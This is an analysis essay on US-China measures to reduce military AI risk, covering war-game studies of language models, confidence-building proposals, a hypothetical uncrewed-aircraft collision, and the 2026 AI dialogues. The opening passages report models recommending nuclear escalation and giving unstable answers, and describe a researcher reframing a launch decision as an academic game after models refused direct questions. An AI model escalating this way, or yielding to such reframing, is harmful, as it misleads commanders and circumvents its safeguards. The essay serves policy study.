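The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on just 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, although the runs differed only in the order of the options. In a military adviser, this may be as serious a fault as aggression, because an officer who asks once sees a single confident recommendation and cannot tell that asking again might produce a different one.

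Shortly before the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026, CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* warned that DeepSeek, a Chinese model, had recommended using nuclear weapons more than 10 per cent of the time. In the August study by the same researchers, no model exceeded 1.9 per cent. The earlier comparison covered seven models and the later one eight, and other changes may explain the gap. But it would be unwise to base a claim about Chinese AI in general on either figure.

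The language of a prompt can also affect how often a model recommends a nuclear strike. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the same invented crisis in different languages. Two countries had competed for a resource through nine scripted rounds of escalation, and the model, playing the only side with nuclear weapons, had to choose the final move. A launch would win the game with no possibility of retaliation. Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game because several models had refused to answer a direct question about launching. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

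These conditions differ greatly from those in a real command system. A model that treats a launch as a winning move in a game may not recommend one to a general, and a military would presumably test a model and consult other sources of advice. Jensen and colleagues say that their multiple-choice format is not meant to reproduce how anyone uses these models. The experiments show that some general-purpose models escalate readily and give inconsistent advice, but they cannot establish how likely a war is, because that also depends on who consults the model and whether anyone acts on the answer.

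### Whether people are the greater danger

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) takes this objection further, arguing that such studies test a situation that governments will not allow. There is no data from past nuclear wars to train a model on, and an enemy could try to deceive it with false inputs. American law calls for a human in nuclear decisions. Above all, political leaders, especially authoritarian ones, do not want to hand over the most important decision of their lives. The commentary also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals published by the PLA, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions.

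The commentary somewhat exaggerates what it criticizes. It reports that the models in Payne's study "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time", but that figure presumably includes lesser nuclear steps, since Payne calls strategic attacks rare. The PLA evidence is also weaker than it looks, because a military would be unlikely to publicize its most secret nuclear projects. But the argument about leaders' motives is persuasive, and it makes it seem unlikely that leaders would deliberately give AI launch authority.

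It does much less to answer Sun and Qi, who are concerned with what happens before a leader decides. A president can keep full authority over nuclear weapons and still rely on information that AI has filtered. AI Frontiers accepts that AI makes war between people more likely by driving an arms race, spreading deception and error, and helping new weapons shorten the time for a response. It says that leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming nuclear strike and weigh a response, and that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons could leave them less than ten. AI may help guide these weapons, but much of the time is lost because they fly around sensors, so it is hard to say how much of this danger comes from AI.

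Sun also writes that crises rarely come from machine failures alone and more often involve governments misreading each other. The two sides therefore disagree less than the commentary's title suggests. Both expect people to make the fatal decision, and they differ mainly over how much attention AI's role in nuclear command deserves.

The 2026 American and Israeli war with Iran gives some idea of how fast AI-assisted war can move. AI helped the attackers track and sort targets, and American forces struck more than 10,000 of them in the first four weeks. AI Frontiers points out that nobody has linked the decision to go to war to AI. Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, so the war is a poor guide to what would happen if China and the United States fought at that pace.

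## Zhang's risk-reduction measures and their use for military AI

Zhang's programme of December 2025 has three layers: contact between leaders and ministries, regular dialogues between diplomats and officers, and military confidence-building measures, agreed steps that lower the risk of misreading the other side. He had ships, aircraft and nuclear weapons in mind, not AI, but much of the programme would also apply to military AI. A rule about how close one aircraft may come to another, for example, makes sense whether a pilot or a computer is flying. The programme would help much less in a dispute about what happened inside the other side's software.

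### The programme of December 2025

Zhang thought the most important step was for the two presidents to exchange visits in 2026, followed by regular contact between foreign and defence ministers. Hotlines already link the presidents, the defence departments and the foreign ministries. He wanted officials to use them more often and with less advance arrangement, including before a crisis begins.

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 and Xi visited Washington in September. After the second visit, the two governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They may find it harder to agree on the content of these contacts. Zhang's first topic for them is Taiwan, which for him includes opposing the island's independence. Trump made a weaker commitment in November, when he told Xi that the United States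 "does not support" independence, according to China Military's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

For the second layer, Zhang listed ten kinds of dialogue that the two countries had set up since the Cold War, many of which have since stalled or ended. He would keep the talks on maritime safety and defence policy and concentrate on four others. One is the dialogue between the joint staffs, which would bring more senior officers into contact. The other three would bring together diplomats and defence officials, with one dialogue on Asia-Pacific security, one on arms control and non-proliferation, and one on strategic stability. He argued that the number of dialogues matters little compared with whether they continue and produce results.

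The third layer is the most detailed. Zhang wanted the two militaries to improve their rules for air and sea encounters and their system for notifying each other of major military activities. He also proposed notice of ballistic missile launches, a joint statement on nuclear failsafe and a mutual promise not to use nuclear weapons first. To keep third countries from drawing the two powers into a war, China could reaffirm that it will never use force to settle disputes with its neighbours, and the United States could declare its alliances purely defensive. These two statements would probably change little, because Washington already describes its alliances that way and the Philippines would want more than a statement from Beijing.

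### Mutual vulnerability and no first use

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after absorbing a nuclear attack, so neither had a reason to strike first. Strategists called this mutually assured destruction. Zhang writes that stability between China and the United States must instead rest on "mutually assured vulnerability".

He does not explain the difference, but the usual argument concerns the size of the arsenals. China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States and, on this view, does not need to match it. China needs only some of its weapons to survive an attack and reach their targets, provided that Washington accepts this vulnerability and does not try to escape it through missile defences or precise strikes on Chinese launchers. AI could end this mutual vulnerability through the danger Qi describes, in which better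 reconnaissance lets one side find the other's nuclear forces.

American governments have long had to take Chinese retaliation into account, but they have avoided endorsing mutual vulnerability as a principle. One worry is that Japan and other allies would doubt that Washington would take nuclear risks for them. Another is that Beijing, feeling safe from nuclear attack, would be more willing to use conventional force. Endorsing the principle would also be awkward while the United States is spending heavily on missile defence.

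No first use meets similar resistance. China has promised since 1964 not to use nuclear weapons first. The United States keeps the option of using them first in extreme circumstances, partly to deter a devastating non-nuclear attack on itself or its allies. The Biden administration considered and rejected a no-first-use policy in its 2022 nuclear review, citing the non-nuclear weapons that rivals were building. American critics also doubt that China would keep its promise in a war it was losing, and no inspection could show that it would.

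Zhang does not answer these objections in the December article. They make a no-first-use commitment the part of his programme least likely to be adopted, but missile launch notifications and a failsafe statement do not depend on it. China already exchanges launch notifications with Russia.

"Strategic stability" has become an official slogan. In Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". A report from the state news agency Xinhua, carried by China Military, applies the phrase to the whole relationship and mentions trade, drugs and online fraud, but not nuclear weapons. The two governments may hold the dialogue Zhang wants under that name without either accepting his view of what it should be based on.

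### An invented collision

In a hypothetical case, a Chinese uncrewed aircraft is following an American patrol aircraft over the South China Sea when it turns and hits the American aircraft, which crashes with its crew on board. The Chinese operators, who had lost contact with their aircraft shortly before, say they sent no command to turn. Their superiors do not know whether the software failed or someone else gave an order. US officials know only that a Chinese aircraft has destroyed an American one.

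A hotline would be the most useful measure in the first hours. Beijing could tell Washington that it was investigating and, if its leaders were sure, that they had ordered no attack. The two sides could also use the hotline to keep their rescue ships apart. Beijing would not know the cause, so the call could not establish it. If Beijing blamed the software and later found that someone had ordered the attack, Washington would have little reason to believe the next call. A short message agreed in advance would be safer. It would admit that the aircraft was Chinese and that the cause was unknown, and Chinese leaders could send it before they had settled on a position.

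Some evidence suggests that communication matters in such a case. Zhu Rongsheng (2021), in *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨*, a Tsinghua CISS paper on military AI, describes a war game run by RAND, an American research institute, in which the two countries had deployed large numbers of uncrewed systems in East Asia. With poor communication and a fast-moving battlefield, they lost control of the crisis and ended up in a local war. A war game is not a forecast, but this combination of poor communication and speed would worry commanders.

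The four dialogues would do little that day, and none would show what caused the turn. Their value would come from earlier meetings. If the joint staffs had discussed uncrewed patrols, American officers might know which Chinese command ran them and whom to call. Afterwards, the two sides could use the Asia-Pacific talks to argue about where such aircraft should fly, though they would quickly return to China's objection to the American patrols. The arms control talks could consider limits on uncrewed aircraft, and the strategic stability talks would matter if either aircraft had been tracking submarines that carry nuclear missiles.

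Encounter rules would settle more, because radar tracks could show which aircraft came too close, and how fast, even if nobody knew why. Engineers could also write a minimum distance into an uncrewed aircraft's software. The software would not take risks to impress commanders, as Blair suspected Wang Wei of doing in 2001. But the rules would have to specify how they apply to uncrewed aircraft, including who answers a radio call and what the aircraft must do when it loses contact with its operators. They would not show whether the software had failed to follow them or somebody had switched them off.

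Notice of military activities would help only if the flight was part of an exercise large enough to announce, rather than a routine patrol. With notice, the Americans could have stayed away or at least expected uncrewed aircraft in the area. Notice of missile launches would not affect the collision, but it could stop the Americans from taking a missile test scheduled for the same afternoon as a second attack.

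The nuclear measures could help limit escalation, but they would not help determine who was to blame for the crew's deaths. In a failsafe statement, each side would tell the other that it had taken precautions against an accidental or unauthorised launch. A credible promise of no first use would reduce the fear that a conventional clash was about to become nuclear.

### AI measures from Kahl and Xiao

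Two members of the Brookings–CISS dialogue have proposed measures designed for AI, in replies published with Sisson's article. Neither set is Zhang's. Colin Kahl, the former Pentagon official, suggests eight that the governments could explore:

- a shared classification of AI failures and incidents;
- shared definitions of dangerous military actions involving AI, such as intentional and accidental disruption of another system;
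- an exchange of principles for testing military AI, and of the way each side documents its tests, but not of computer code;
- notice of peacetime exercises that use AI, such as those with drone swarms, followed by reports on safety lessons;
- standard procedures for communicating when a military system using AI has unintended effects;
- a promise not to fake official communications with AI, with agreed ways to verify a text or voice;
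- a promise that in routine peacetime encounters a human must authorise any use of weapons;
- a promise not to use AI to interfere with the other side's nuclear command and communications.

Several of these measures extend ones that Zhang already wants. Kahl's exercise notices would fit into the existing notification system, and his protection against faked voices would make a hotline more trustworthy. In the hypothetical collision, the standard procedure for unintended effects would help most, because it would let Beijing make a statement before it knew the cause. The promise about weapons would not apply, since nobody fired one. Negotiators who want to cover collisions would have to regulate manoeuvres as well as weapons.

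Xiao Qian of CISS starts with political relations, arguing that rebuilding basic trust is the only viable path. She wants the two countries to stop treating AI as a struggle that only one can win. She also wants them to define the sensitive areas in which they cannot cooperate, and to avoid constantly expanding those areas. She says they should then work together on AI safety and help developing countries build up their own AI. Kahl thinks some measures are worth taking even while distrust remains. Their disagreement resembles the dispute over prevention and escalation control, with the Chinese participant seeking a better relationship and the American seeking procedures that would work even when relations are bad.

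The difference narrowed in August 2026, when Xiao proposed that the relevant government agencies name emergency contact points for AI, which could later grow into a fuller system of crisis communication. Much like Kahl, she argued that when trust is low, a government may have little time or information to tell a technical failure from an attack. She also pointed out that the people who best understand advanced AI work mostly in companies and universities, while governments have the authority to act in a crisis. Emergency contacts would therefore be of limited use unless they could reach those experts.

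### What the other side can verify

Kahl acknowledges a serious obstacle to controlling military AI, which he calls a "double-distinguishability problem". Countries find it hard to control a technology when they cannot tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and a drone or satellite that uses AI may also look exactly like one that does not. Inspectors could in principle examine the software, but the access they would need might expose weaknesses or help them spy, so one or both governments might refuse.

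Agreements on visible behaviour should be easier to enforce than limits on the use of AI. Satellites can detect a missile launch, so a country that receives notice of one can check whether it happened as announced, and radar can show whether an aircraft kept its distance. But no outside sensor can show whether a person or a program decided to turn the aircraft, which limits the comparison with nuclear arms control.

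After the hypothetical collision, Beijing could hand over its flight data. The data might reveal how the aircraft navigated and what it could detect, and Washington could still suspect that someone had edited it. Sun Chenghao proposes detailed logs of AI errors, as well as crisis channels with technical means to distinguish a failure from a hostile act. He does not explain how one side would check the other's logs.

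Two measures could partly get around this problem. The governments could agree in advance that whoever operates an uncrewed aircraft is responsible for the damage it does, whatever the cause. Beijing could then apologise and pay compensation without first proving that the software had failed. Washington would still need to know whether another aircraft might do the same thing, so Beijing could also ground all aircraft of that type while it investigated. American sensors could largely confirm the grounding, and it would be more convincing than a telephone call because China would lose the use of those aircraft in the meantime. Grounding would lower the immediate danger, though it would not prove that the collision was an accident.

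American sceptics also worry that China will not keep its promises. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), a commentary by Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler of CNAS, a Washington think tank, acknowledges Beijing's poor record, citing the 2015 agreement on cybersecurity. Stokes and Remler still want talks on conventional weapons that use AI, including what should happen if one country's autonomous ship collides with another's. They think an exchange of views would help each side tell accidents from intended uses. That seems right for common failures that the two sides have discussed beforehand, but less so for new ones.

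### China's official position

On 13 December 2021, China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, submitted a position paper on regulating the military use of AI at a review conference of the UN convention that restricts certain conventional weapons. Zhu describes the paper as a set of proposals for maintaining international stability in an age of AI.

The defence ministry restated the position on 11 March 2026, after a reporter asked about American use of AI in operations against Venezuela and Iran. In *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*, ministry spokesman Jiang Bin (2026) warned against letting algorithms decide who lives and dies or letting AI too heavily influence decisions about war. He also opposed using a lead in AI to seek "absolute military dominance" and called for global rules centred on the United Nations.

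The ministry published the statement in Chinese and English. Both versions say that humans must have the leading role in military AI, but only the English one adds that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control". A leading role could mean that people set the aims and machines carry them out, whereas control suggests that someone can intervene in a particular attack. The difference may just be loose translation, but an American negotiator would want to know which version Beijing stands by.

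Zhang agrees with his government that turning AI into weapons is dangerous and that rules should include every country. He also shares its support for no first use. He went further in January 2024 by proposing US-China talks that would cover AI weapons, whereas Jiang mentioned no bilateral talks. Zhang's published remarks on AI do not address verification or human control, which is central to the official position. The ministry's wording and Kahl's measures fit his general approach, but that does not show that he accepts them.

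A global rule also seems a long way off. Yang reports in *'Machine warfare is coming'* that Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, said at Tsinghua that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic for now. Geiss wanted Washington and Beijing to discuss a moratorium on crossing technical thresholds that scientists would define. At the same event, the retired Chinese colonel Zhou Bo said the two countries should lead in making the rules. Having them lead may be quicker, but it fits poorly with Zhang's complaint in 2023 that a few powers write rules for everyone else.

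### Official talks since 2024

Biden and Xi's November 2024 understanding on human control of nuclear weapons remains the clearest agreement between the two governments on military AI. It leaves both militaries free to use AI for early warning, planning and finding targets, and it has no means of verification.

In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun (2026) considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He suggests dividing nuclear operations into steps, identifying the risks of each and agreeing on limits. He also wants Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle of human control. But he advises against rushing into substantive military talks, because nuclear forces are too sensitive and trust is too low. CNAS, by contrast, calls military AI the "most tractable" AI issue between the two countries, since both want to avoid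 unintended escalation. So far, the governments have mostly proceeded in the sequence Sun suggests, starting with civilian AI.

When Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to open official talks, the Chinese announcement included no agenda. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful AI models from spreading to groups outside government control, and he expected them to begin within four to eight weeks, according to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The talks took about four months to begin.

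On 24 September, China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of a round of trade talks in the United States, Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). It was the first under the trade arrangement, although officials had already met on AI in Geneva in 2024. At the September talks in New York, Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents and left chip export controls out of it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

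By the end of Xi's state visit that week, the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold another round of talks in November (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump nevertheless said he was reluctant to add guardrails that might make the United States lose its lead (ChinaTechNews.com, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

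The incident channel closely resembles what Xiao had asked for in August, but the governments have left the important details open. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, said they still had to settle which incidents to report, how soon, with what information, and what should happen if one side failed to report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that in mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

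The AI talks began within the two countries' trade consultations, and the planned channel is meant mainly for incidents involving advanced AI models. A crash at sea, like the invented collision, would go first to the two militaries, whose crisis communications the governments are improving separately. If software caused the crash, the people who could explain it might not be part of either channel. The governments could fix this fairly easily by linking the two channels and rehearsing a joint call.

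The presidents may have moved closer on human control when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would extend the 2024 understanding well beyond nuclear weapons. The Chinese account is vaguer. China Military reported that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but it did not mention military operations or an agreement on them. Even Bessent's version would probably not cover a routine patrol by an uncrewed aircraft, since that is not a major operation.

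Five days later, Gilad Abiri (2026) suggested in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The article still gave November as the date of the next round, and it is unclear whether that round took place.
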